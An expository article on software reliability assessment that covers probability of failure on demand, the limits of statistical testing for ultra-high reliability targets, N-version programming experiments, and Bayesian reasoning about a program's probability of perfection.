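# Probability of Perfection and Conservative Bayesian Inference in Software Reliability Assessment

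## What it means to give software a probability of failure

Software reliability assessment is the work of estimating how often a program will fail in use. It matters most for safety-critical software, such as the programs that shut down a nuclear reactor or control an airliner in flight, where a failure can kill people. Regulators and engineers set numerical targets for how often these systems may fail, and some of these targets are far too low for testing to demonstrate. Since the 1990s a small group of researchers, mainly at City, University of London and at SRI International in California, has worked on this problem. They use proofs and other evidence of correctness to estimate the probability that the program will never suffer a critical failure, which they call a probability of perfection. They then combine that probability with test results through conservative Bayesian inference,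 which assumes the worst wherever an assessor has not stated a belief.

All of this assumes that a program can have a probability of failure, which is not obvious. It makes sense to give a valve a failure rate because metal parts corrode, fatigue and vary slightly in manufacture, but software does not wear out. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) report that many practising engineers distrust the statistical treatment of software, and they suggest that a program's reliability should be given as either 1 or 0.

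### Where the chance comes from

Bev Littlewood of City's Centre for Software Reliability answered this objection by separating a fault from the failures it causes. Engineers call software failures "systematic" to distinguish them from the "random" failures of hardware. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) accepts "systematic" as a description of the fault, because a program that fails once on some input will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault. But the inputs come from weather, machinery and people, and nobody can predict when that particular input will next arrive, so the failures occur by chance.

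A few definitions make this exact. A *demand* is an occasion on which a system has to act, such as a reactor condition that requires shutdown. The *operational profile* is the set of frequencies with which different demands occur in real use. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from that profile. Write q(x) for the relative frequency of demand x, and let ω(x) equal 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. Then

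pfd = Σ q(x) ω(x),

where the sum runs over all possible demands. The program determines ω, which involves no chance at all. The chance is all in q.

Suppose a shutdown program always fails on one particular combination of pressure and temperature and handles every other demand correctly. If that combination makes up one demand in 20,000, the program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 1/20,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. At a plant where the combination makes up one demand in 500, the same code has a pfd of 2 × 10⁻³, which is 40 times higher.

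A pfd therefore applies to a program in a particular environment. Littlewood gives the example of an operating system, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. Daniels and Tudor cite the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, which they attribute to a change in operational profile from its predecessor, Ariane 4.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends a pfd for a protection system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. For a system that controls a dangerous process continuously, it recommends a *failure rate*, the expected number of failures per hour. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to achieve a pfd of 10⁻³, while the usual requirement for flight-control software is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. A rate per flight may describe the danger better than a rate per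 hour, because flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

### The independent-trials model

To get from a single demand to a working lifetime, assessors need a model of how demands follow one another. The standard one makes two assumptions: the outcome on one demand is independent of the outcomes on the others, and the pfd, written p, stays the same throughout. The chance of surviving n demands is then

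(1 − p)ⁿ.

Statisticians call such a sequence a Bernoulli process, and coin tossing is the usual example. Suppose a reactor protection system with a pfd of 10⁻³ meets one demand a year for 40 years. The probability that it handles all 40 correctly is 0.999⁴⁰, or about 0.96, so the chance of at least one failure is about 4%. For a system in continuous operation with a constant failure rate λ per hour, the probability of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt).

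Daniels and Tudor call the model "fundamentally flawed" for software, because programs store information from one run to the next and because their surroundings change. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. It works 65,535 times in a row, everyone gains confidence in it, and then it fails. They also imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without trouble before failing on the leap day of 2020.

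Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that Daniels and Tudor never define what counts as a trial. Ladkin requires a trial to have a known starting state, a triggering input and an outcome that is either success or failure. If engineers reset all memory before each trial, the counter cannot carry anything over. Otherwise the trials are not independent, and engineers should not use the formula. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-day case a textbook mistake, because a tester who has not sampled the dates on which the program will run has not tested it against its operational profile. They defend the model for reactor protection, where the previous demand may have come a year earlier and there are good reasons to expect p to stay roughly constant for some time.

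The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor allow that the model may suit a simple safety interlock with no stored state, and Littlewood and Strigini agree that its assumptions are "not always appropriate". The model is well justified for a device that starts afresh on each rare demand, but much harder to defend for a program that runs for months and accumulates state. An assessor who applies it to such a program should justify the choice.

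### Where the figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from

The aviation target follows from a short calculation. US rules require catastrophic failure conditions in airliners, meaning those that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that nobody should expect such a condition to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of the type. The previous edition, from 1988, had much the same wording.

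John Rushby of SRI International shows how this turns into a rate. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, takes a type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 = 9.9 × 10⁶, or about 10⁷ flight-hours.

Suppose that hazard analysis finds ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions in each of ten subsystems, a hundred in all. If each occurs at a rate r per hour, the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's lifetime of 10⁷ hours is 100 × r × 10⁷, or 10⁹ × r. This number is below one only if r is below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

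At exactly 10⁻⁹ the expected number is one, so the figure is at the limit of what the rule allows, with no margin. Any single condition then has about a 1% chance of occurring at some time in the fleet's life. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the same target differently. It starts with an objective of less than one accident per ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) from all of an aircraft's systems together, and divides by an assumed hundred failure conditions. Both versions assume this round number rather than counting the conditions on a real aircraft.

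Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate that, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that meets the target has a probability of about 0.1 of failing catastrophically at least once. Rushby's figure of 3,000 flight hours per aircraft per year gives nearly the same result: the fleet flies 9 × 10⁷ hours, and at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour the probability is 1 − e^(−0.09), or about 0.09. Since an aircraft has many such systems, the target is not excessive, but it is several orders of magnitude stricter than anyone can demonstrate by running the software and counting failures.

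### What a proof delivers

Engineers can also examine the program itself. In *formal verification*, they construct a machine-checked proof that a program or design satisfies a formal specification. As Rushby describes it, they state the software's requirements in mathematical notation, describe the software in the same kind of notation, and use a tool such as a theorem prover to show that the software as described meets the requirements. Unlike a test, which covers one input at a time, a proof covers every input that the specification admits, including combinations that no tester would think to try.

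The result of a proof is true or false. Because the proof does not use the operational profile, it cannot produce a failure rate. A proof is also relative to its specification, which can be wrong. Daniels and Tudor recall an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in September 1993. A requirement allowed the ground spoilers and thrust reversers to deploy only when both main landing-gear struts registered weight on the wheels. The software followed this requirement, and a proof that it did so could have been flawless, but the braking devices deployed late and the delay contributed to the accident.

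Attaching a probability to the proof, say 99% that it is sound, would not tell an assessor how often the program fails. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that even if we knew the proof was wrong, the program's failure rate could be very high or very low. Daniels and Tudor quote a similar warning from DO-178C, the current edition of the guidance for airborne software, that developing software to one of its assurance levels does not imply a failure rate for that software.

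### Doubt about the number itself

So far p has been a fixed quantity, but in practice nobody knows its value. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use a coin to explain how this uncertainty differs from chance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. This uncertainty is *aleatory*, and no amount of study removes it. Real coins may be biased, though, and a person may not know the probability of heads. That uncertainty is *epistemic*, and it shrinks as the person observes more tosses. For a protection system, uncertainty about the value of p is epistemic, and the uncertainty that remains once p is given, about whether the next demand will cause a failure, is aleatory.

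Bayesian statistics expresses epistemic uncertainty as a probability distribution over the possible values of p. These probabilities measure an assessor's strength of belief. The distribution before the evidence is the *prior*, and the distribution after it is the *posterior*. The link between them is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed evidence for each possible value of p. Bayes' rule states that

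posterior(p) = prior(p) × likelihood(p) ÷ total,

where the total is the sum of prior × likelihood over all the candidate values, so that the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an assessor believes that a system's pfd is 10⁻², 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, with prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The system handles 500 test demands, drawn from the operational profile, without failure. Under the independent-trials model, the likelihood of that record given a pfd of p is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰.

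| pfd | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.3 | 0.0066 | 0.0020 | 0.004 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.5 | 0.606 | 0.303 | 0.612 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 | 0.951 | 0.190 | 0.384 |

The tests have almost ruled out the worst value. They do little to distinguish between the other two, because a system with a pfd of 10⁻³ will usually handle 500 demands without failing. The assessor calculates a single probability of failure on the next demand by averaging the candidate values, weighting each by its probability. The tests lower this average from 3.5 × 10⁻³ to 6.9 × 10⁻⁴.

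The answer depends on the assessor's prior beliefs. A more optimistic colleague with priors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would calculate 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ from the same 500 successes, a little over a third of the first assessor's figure. Both calculations are correct, but the assessors disagree about what was reasonable to believe before testing began, and the test results cannot resolve that disagreement.

A test record thus enters the calculation through the likelihood, but a proof has no equally clear way in. A proof surely ought to affect what an assessor believes, yet Bayes' rule alone does not determine how much. At Sizewell B, the assessors had evidence from the development process, extensive testing and a very large static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Experts weighed all this informally. By Littlewood's account, they agreed that it justified a pfd of 10⁻³ but not the 10⁻⁴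 originally required, and 10⁻³ proved sufficient once engineers had re-examined the safety case for the whole plant. The experts may well have been right, but nobody could retrace the steps from the evidence to the number. The researchers at City and SRI wanted a calculation that others could check, so they had to work out how a proof and a test record can support one number, which neither logic nor statistics had settled for them.

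## Why testing cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability, 1985–1993

Anyone can retrace the steps from a test record to a reliability figure, which gives testing an advantage over the other evidence that the Sizewell assessors weighed. The difficulty is the amount of testing that a strict target requires. In separate papers published in 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center and Littlewood and Strigini calculated this amount for targets like aviation's 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. By then engineers had tried to get round the problem by having several teams write the same program and choosing the output by vote, but experiments and theory in the 1980s had shown that this worked less well than its advocates hoped.

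### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

Suppose an assessor wants to show that a program's pfd is below some bound b, and the program handles n demands from its operational profile without failing. If the pfd were really b or worse, the independent-trials model would give such a run a probability of at most (1 − b)ⁿ. The assessor picks n large enough to make this 1% or less:

(1 − b)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which gives n ≥ ln 0.01 ÷ ln(1 − b), or about 4.6/b.

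Statisticians then speak of 99% confidence that the pfd is below b, meaning that a program with a pfd of b would pass the test only one time in a hundred. For a system in continuous operation, testing is measured in hours instead of demands and the condition becomes e^(−λt) ≤ 0.01, so t must be at least 4.6/λ.

| Claim | Failure-free testing for 99% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| pfd below 10⁻³ | 4,603 demands | 3 days, at one demand a minute |
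| pfd below 10⁻⁴ | 46,050 demands | 32 days, at one demand a minute |
| Failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour | 46,000 hours | 5.3 years |
| Failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 4.6 billion hours | 525,000 years |

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the first three results in round numbers and report that the Sizewell B protection software completed a test of this kind. Even if an assessor required only 50% confidence instead of 99%, the test in the last row would still take 79,000 years.

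All of these figures assume that the program does not fail during testing. If it fails once and the assessor leaves it unchanged, the number of demands required rises from 4,603 to about 6,600. If engineers repair it, they may introduce a new fault, so the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the count.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from life testing, the traditional way to measure hardware reliability. Engineers run one or more copies of a system under operating conditions and record when the copies fail. The system in their example is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. That amounts to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, which is ten times stricter than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

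If the test stops at the first failure, its expected length is 10¹⁰ hours divided by the number of copies tested. One copy would take about 1.14 million years, ten copies 114,000 years and 10,000 copies 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because each is an expensive fault-tolerant system. Even these times are optimistic, since one failure gives a very poor estimate of a failure rate.

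Developers do not usually test a program and leave it alone, though. They find a fault, fix it and test again, and the failure rate falls as they go. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the falling rate and uses the curve to predict the rate after the latest fix, before anyone has tested the result. Butler and Finelli asked whether this would shorten the wait. They took data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan in which a program called A1 went from failing on 98% of inputs at the first recorded stage to 0.077% at the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of the six rates gives

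ln(failure probability per input) = 0.2358 − 1.415k,

where k is the number of bugs removed. Each removal therefore divides the failure probability by about 4.1.

A flight-control system reads about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, so a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per mission becomes 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line drops below that value once testers have removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so the testers would have to wait about 340,000 years to see it. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

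Even these waits are probably too short. Over A1's last three recorded removals, the failure probability fell by a factor of only about 1.5 each time, whereas the fitted line uses a factor of 4.1 for every removal. Littlewood and his colleagues explain that debugging slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later fixes remove faults that are harder to find and matter less. They cite Adams's study of large IBM systems, in which a third of the discovered faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

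### The Bayesian version

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to the same conclusion through Bayes' rule. Take an assessor with no idea how good a program is, who treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under this uniform prior, the probability that the program survives n demands is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability that it survives 2n demands is 1/(2n + 1). So the chance that a program with n successes behind it will survive another n is

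(n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1),

which is only just above one half. A thousand successes make it about an even bet that the next thousand will go well. To have an even chance of 10⁹ hours without failure, the assessor needs to have seen about 10⁹ hours already.

A uniform prior is an odd one for safety-critical software. It gives a probability of one half to the program failing on most of its demands, and nobody who has watched a competent team build a shutdown system believes that. A more favourable prior does help, but the help comes from the prior. Suppose the assessor's beliefs about a failure rate λ follow the density b e^(−bλ), where b is a number of hours that grows with the assessor's optimism. After t hours without failure, the chance of surviving T more is

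(b + t) ÷ (b + t + T).

Bayesian updating adds the test hours to b. For a 10,000-hour test to leave an even chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours, b must already be 999,990,000, so the assessor must have been almost exactly as confident before the test as after it.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini considered whether such confidence could come from reliability growth, calculations based on redundant components, or evidence that the developers had followed good engineering practice. Each supports a limited reliability claim, and together they support a stronger one, but even that would often fall several orders of magnitude short of what some real applications required. A regulator could then refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or set a less strict requirement and admit that the decision was about acceptable risk.

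They also criticised aviation's alternative. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on the 1993 paper, recalls their summary of DO-178B, the predecessor of today's guidance for airborne software. According to that summary, DO-178B asked for a very low failure probability but, because nobody could prove that a system had achieved it, accepted some other, insufficient method of certification. Some readers called this a caricature. Others took the 1993 argument as a defence of the guidance, reasoning that regulators could not reasonably demand an impossible demonstration.

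### Voting among independently written programs

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by duplicating components. In *N-version programming*, the software equivalent, separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. Butler and Finelli show why this looked promising. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, the probability that two or more fail together on an input is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input a second, the probability of system failure in an hour is then about 10⁻⁸, and nobody has had to measure a probability smaller than 10⁻⁶. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

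*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every program. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a separately written reference program.

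The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs failed independently, at least two would be expected to fail together on only about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

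About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Programs from different universities had failures in common, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

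Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalize too far from their experiment, which tested one application using student-written programs of at most about a thousand lines. They did not conclude that voting is useless, and their data show that it helps. Littlewood and colleagues report that the average two-out-of-three system assembled from the 27 programs was about ten times more reliable than the average single program. But some of those systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average is of little use to someone who has to approve a particular system.

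Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the screening. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed together, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. The specification asked for the smallest circle containing three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

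A majority vote among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from the 27 of the 48 programs that never failed. At least two of them appear in 10,296 of the 17,296 possible trios, where the third program cannot outvote them. Voting also limited the failures caused by the worst program, which failed 10,469 times by itself, but some trios still failed on 419 inputs because two of their members shared a mistake.

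Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment, even with better programs, can show that software versions fail independently at the reliability levels that matter. Suppose single versions fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so that independence predicts coincident failures at around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the true rate is 10⁻⁷. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no coincident failures. The testers would conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of hundreds. To collect useful data, experimenters must use programs that fail fairly often and then extrapolate to more reliable ones.

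### Why separate teams fail together

The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment could fail together without any team copying another. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They consider the population of all programs that teams might write to a given specification, and define θ(x) as the proportion that fail on demand x. Littlewood and his colleagues call θ(x) the *difficulty* of the demand. Developing two versions independently means drawing two programs at random from this population, so both fail on a particular demand x with probability θ(x)².

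In operation the demand is random too, so the chance of a double failure is the average of θ(x)² over the operational profile. For any varying quantity, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. The average of θ is the average pfd of a single version, and hence

system pfd = (average pfd)² + Var(θ).

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared term alone. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand is equally difficult, which is hard to believe of any real task. When one program fails, the demand was probably a difficult one, so the other program is more likely to have failed too. Keeping the teams completely separate does not prevent this.

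The effect can be large even when few programs fail on any one demand. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average version has a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and no demand causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would be enough to bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹, but their model requires seventeen. They had to invent the distribution of difficulty because no data on it existed.

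If the teams find the same things difficult because they work in the same way, a project could make them work differently, for instance by imposing different programming languages or testing regimes. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. Methods A and B now have their own difficulty functions, θA and θB. Both programs fail on demand x with probability θA(x)θB(x), and averaging over the profile gives

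system pfd = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if the demands that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, in which case the pair is more reliable than it would be if its two members failed independently.

As an invented example, suppose there are two kinds of hard demand, each making up 1% of all demands, and every program handles all other demands correctly. Programs written by method A fail on 20% of the first kind and none of the second, so their average pfd is 0.002. The second channel also has an average pfd of 0.002 in every row below, and the rows differ only in which demands it fails on.

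| Method used for the second channel | Its difficulty on the first kind | Its difficulty on the second kind | pfdA × pfdB | Covariance | System pfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A | 0.20 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | +3.96 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mostly different | 0.01 | 0.19 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | +1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Opposite | 0 | 0.20 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | −4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |

Forcing the teams to work differently helps considerably here, since even the middle row is 20 times better than the top one. The middle row is still five times worse than independence, although 95% of the second channel's failures are on demands where the first never fails. When most demands are easy for every team, a slight overlap among the hard ones is enough to make the covariance positive. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a non-negative covariance as the likely case and Eckhardt and Lee's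 result as the worst case.

The formula is of limited use to an assessor because it gives an average over all the pairs of programs that the teams might have written, and the pair actually installed may be much better or worse. Estimating θ(x) for a new system would also require commissioning many versions of it. Multiplying two pfds of 10⁻⁴ to claim 10⁻⁸ assumes that the versions' failures hardly ever coincide, and confirming the claim by direct testing would take 460 million demands. Littlewood and Rushby later avoided the covariance by pairing a tested channel with one that may be perfect.

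Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 families, though certification did not depend on it. But Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch wrong requirements.

### What testing can measure

None of this rules out measurement at more modest levels. A pfd of 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 demands, and a month of simulated demands is a reasonable expense for a nuclear plant. Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can exercise quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure for a system with their target of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission depends on how often it receives an input:

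| Inputs in operation | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| Ten per second | 1.14 million years |
| One per minute | 1,900 years |
| One per hour | 32 years |
| One per day | 1.3 years |
| One per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli did not expect much from testing slow systems faster than real time. Such systems usually do more work on each input, so each test takes longer, and somebody has to decide whether each answer is right. Debugging them up to the target also takes a long time. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), an earlier version of their 1993 paper, applies the growth curve for program A1 to a system with one input a minute and a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Even with tests running a thousand times faster than real operation, finding the last of the 17 bugs would take 42 years. They also set slow systems aside because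 their subject was "real-time" software, and they did not think slow systems really qualified. But a reactor protection system that meets one demand a year is extremely slow, which is why the nuclear industry could use statistical testing when the makers of flight controls could not.

In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can claim, though later writers often credited them with one, usually a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. What an assessor can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. The same budget now buys more testing, because fast, cheap computers can run tests on emulators, programs that imitate the real hardware. A million emulated copies would complete 4.6 billion hours of testing in a little over six months.

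At that scale, the number of tests is less of a worry than the need for a *test oracle*, a means of deciding whether each output is correct, and for emulated demands that resemble real ones. If the oracle overlooks a certain kind of wrong answer, the record will look free of failures however long the test runs. Requirements have also risen. Sizewell B's whole protection system had to achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁷, and by 2011 the design proposed for a newer British reactor, the EPR, called for 10⁻⁹.

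Littlewood and Strigini would mainly have changed the 1993 paper's treatment of doubt. By 2011 they wanted every claim about a probability of failure on demand to come with a probability that the claim is true, to cover untrustworthy oracles, mistaken assumptions and weak evidence. They also wanted assessors to treat good development practice as evidence that a program may have no faults at all, and to express that evidence as a probability of perfection. Safety standards instead associate a failure rate with the methods they recommend for avoiding faults, removing them and proving their absence.

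## From evidence of correctness to a probability of perfection, 1995–2009

In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) reported from their own experience, which they admitted was limited, that people who build or approve life-critical software think an extra round of verification improves the chance that the software has no dangerous defects. Such people rarely think of it as a way to lower a failure rate. The paper contrasted a "statistical" position, which bases reliability claims on realistic testing, with a "perfectionist" one, which looks for convincing signs that a program is free of defects. During the 1990s and 2000s, a few researchers connected the two positions by asking how probable it is that a program has no dangerous defects.

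### Perfection and correctness

Software is *perfect* if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. It is *correct* if it does what its specification requires, even if the specification is wrong. The A320's braking logic at Warsaw was correct but not perfect. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the example of a fuel management system. Its correctness depends on detailed requirements for pumping fuel between the tanks, while its perfection depends on the aircraft's need for a steady supply to the engines and a distribution of fuel that its structure and balance can tolerate.

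Perfection rules out only failures that matter to the claim and are caused by design faults. A shutdown program that writes the wrong date in its log can therefore still be perfect for safety purposes. Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, notes that a perfect system may still fail because a hardware component breaks.

In the formula for the pfd, perfection means that ω(x) = 0 for every demand x that can occur, so the pfd is zero whatever the operational profile. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, see a practical advantage in this because, unlike a measured pfd, a claim of perfection carries over to a new site even if the frequencies of demands are quite different there, as long as the same range of demands can occur and they call for the same responses.

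### Inferring perfection from clean tests

Jeffrey Voas and his co-authors tried to use testing to show that a program was perfect. *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, by Voas and Miller, defines *testability* as the tendency of code to reveal its faults during random testing. If any faults in a program would quickly cause failures, a long run of tests without failure suggests that it has none. *Confidently Assessing a Zero Probability of Software Failure*, by Voas, Michael and Miller (1993), turned this idea into an assessment method, and a journal version followed in 1995.

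If any fault would make a program fail a random test with probability at least δ, a faulty program passes n tests in a row with probability at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. Voas's group took 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ as the confidence that a program that has passed n tests is perfect.

Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, showed that this confidence can be far from the probability of perfection. They imagine 10,000 programs, of which 200 are perfect, and a test that a faulty program passes 5% of the time. All 200 perfect programs pass, and so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. The confidence is 95%, but only 200 of the roughly 690 programs that passed, or 29%, are perfect.

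The correct calculation uses Bayes' rule. Let P be the assessor's probability, before testing, that the program is perfect. A perfect program passes every test, so its likelihood is 1, while a faulty program has a likelihood of at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. The probability of perfection after n clean tests is therefore at least

P ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − δ)ⁿ].

With P = 0.5, δ = 10⁻³ and n = 4,603, the term (1 − δ)ⁿ is 0.01 and the result is 0.99. The tests have multiplied the odds of perfection by a hundred, from even to 100 to 1. The same tests do much less for an assessor who starts with a lower P or cannot justify such a high δ:

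| Smallest failure probability a fault can cause (δ) | P = 0.5 before testing | P = 0.1 before testing | P = 0.01 before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.990 | 0.917 | 0.503 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.613 | 0.150 | 0.016 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.501 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

In the ordinary analysis, 4,603 failure-free demands support only the claim that the pfd is below 10⁻³. Here they support a claim that the program will never fail, because the assumption about δ rules out every pfd between zero and 10⁻³ before testing begins.

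That assumption is very hard to justify. One way to estimate testability is to plant simple artificial faults in the code and count how often tests reveal them. Real faults may be subtler, such as a mismatch in the interface between two modules or a fault that masks another. Bertolino and Strigini add that debugging first removes the faults that cause frequent failures, so testability tends to fall as a program improves. The small, excellent programs that might be perfect have too few known faults to show what a remaining fault would look like.

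Evidence cannot correct a wrong value of δ either. Bertolino and Strigini (1996) point out in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results* that an assessor who sets a lower bound on a faulty program's pfd gives every smaller non-zero value a prior probability of zero. That probability stays at zero after any number of tests.

Voas and his co-authors also advised developers to make their programs more testable, but this can raise the predicted pfd. Suppose that P is 0.1, that a faulty program fails with probability exactly δ, and that the program passes 1,000 tests. If δ is 10⁻⁴, the predicted pfd is 8.9 × 10⁻⁵. If greater testability raises δ to 10⁻³, the predicted pfd rises to 7.7 × 10⁻⁴, because a faulty program now fails ten times as often and still has a fair chance of passing. The tests catch nearly all faulty programs only when δ is much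 higher. At 10⁻², for example, the predicted pfd drops to 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Bertolino and Strigini recommend improving detection instead, for example by checking the program's internal state during tests. This exposes faults without making the program more likely to fail in service.

### A bound that lasts a lifetime

In their 1998 paper Bertolino and Strigini asked what a probability of perfection is worth once an assessor has one, from whatever source. A perfect program survives any number of demands, and an imperfect one may survive them by luck. The probability of surviving T demands is therefore

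P + (1 − P) × P(an imperfect program survives T demands) ≥ P.

The bound holds for every T, whereas a claim about the pfd gives no such fixed bound, because (1 − p)ᵀ falls towards zero as T grows, however small p is.

The table below gives, for three systems from Bertolino and Strigini, what testing would have to show for a 10% risk of any failure during the system's life. One execution is one demand on the reactor's protection system, one flight or one car journey.

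| System | Executions in its lifetime | pfd that gives a 10% lifetime risk | Clean tests for 99% confidence in that pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection: 30 years, 2 demands a year | 60 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 2,600 |
| Flight-critical system: 400 aircraft, 30 years, 300 flights a year each | 3.6 million | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 157 million |
| Critical system in a car: 1 million cars, 10 years, 300 trips a year each | 3 billion | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 131 billion |

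The number of tests is always about 44 times the number of executions in the lifetime. Running that many is easy for the reactor, but the airline would have to fly its whole fleet for 1,300 years before anyone could approve the software. A 90% probability of perfection gives the same 10% bound in all three rows. It would also satisfy the aviation rule, which testing cannot do, if regulators took "not anticipated to occur" to mean a probability below 10%.

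Few people would accept an airliner on that basis alone, since the bound does not limit how badly an imperfect program behaves. Strigini and Povyakalo consider avionics software with a 90% probability of perfection that would fail on 1% of flights if it were faulty. The fleet in the table makes 120,000 flights a year, so with faulty software it would suffer about three catastrophic failures a day. Projects that aim for very high reliability have sometimes produced very unreliable software. Bertolino and Strigini cite the first delivered version of the Space Shuttle software, which had more than a 1% chance of a synchronisation error each time it started up, and the Ariane 5 guidance system, which was certain to lose the mission.

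A modest amount of realistic testing would expose faults like these. Passing such tests therefore makes it unlikely that a program is very bad, and the probability of perfection complements this evidence by supporting confidence over a lifetime too long to test. Conservative Bayesian inference later let assessors combine the two without inventing a full prior.

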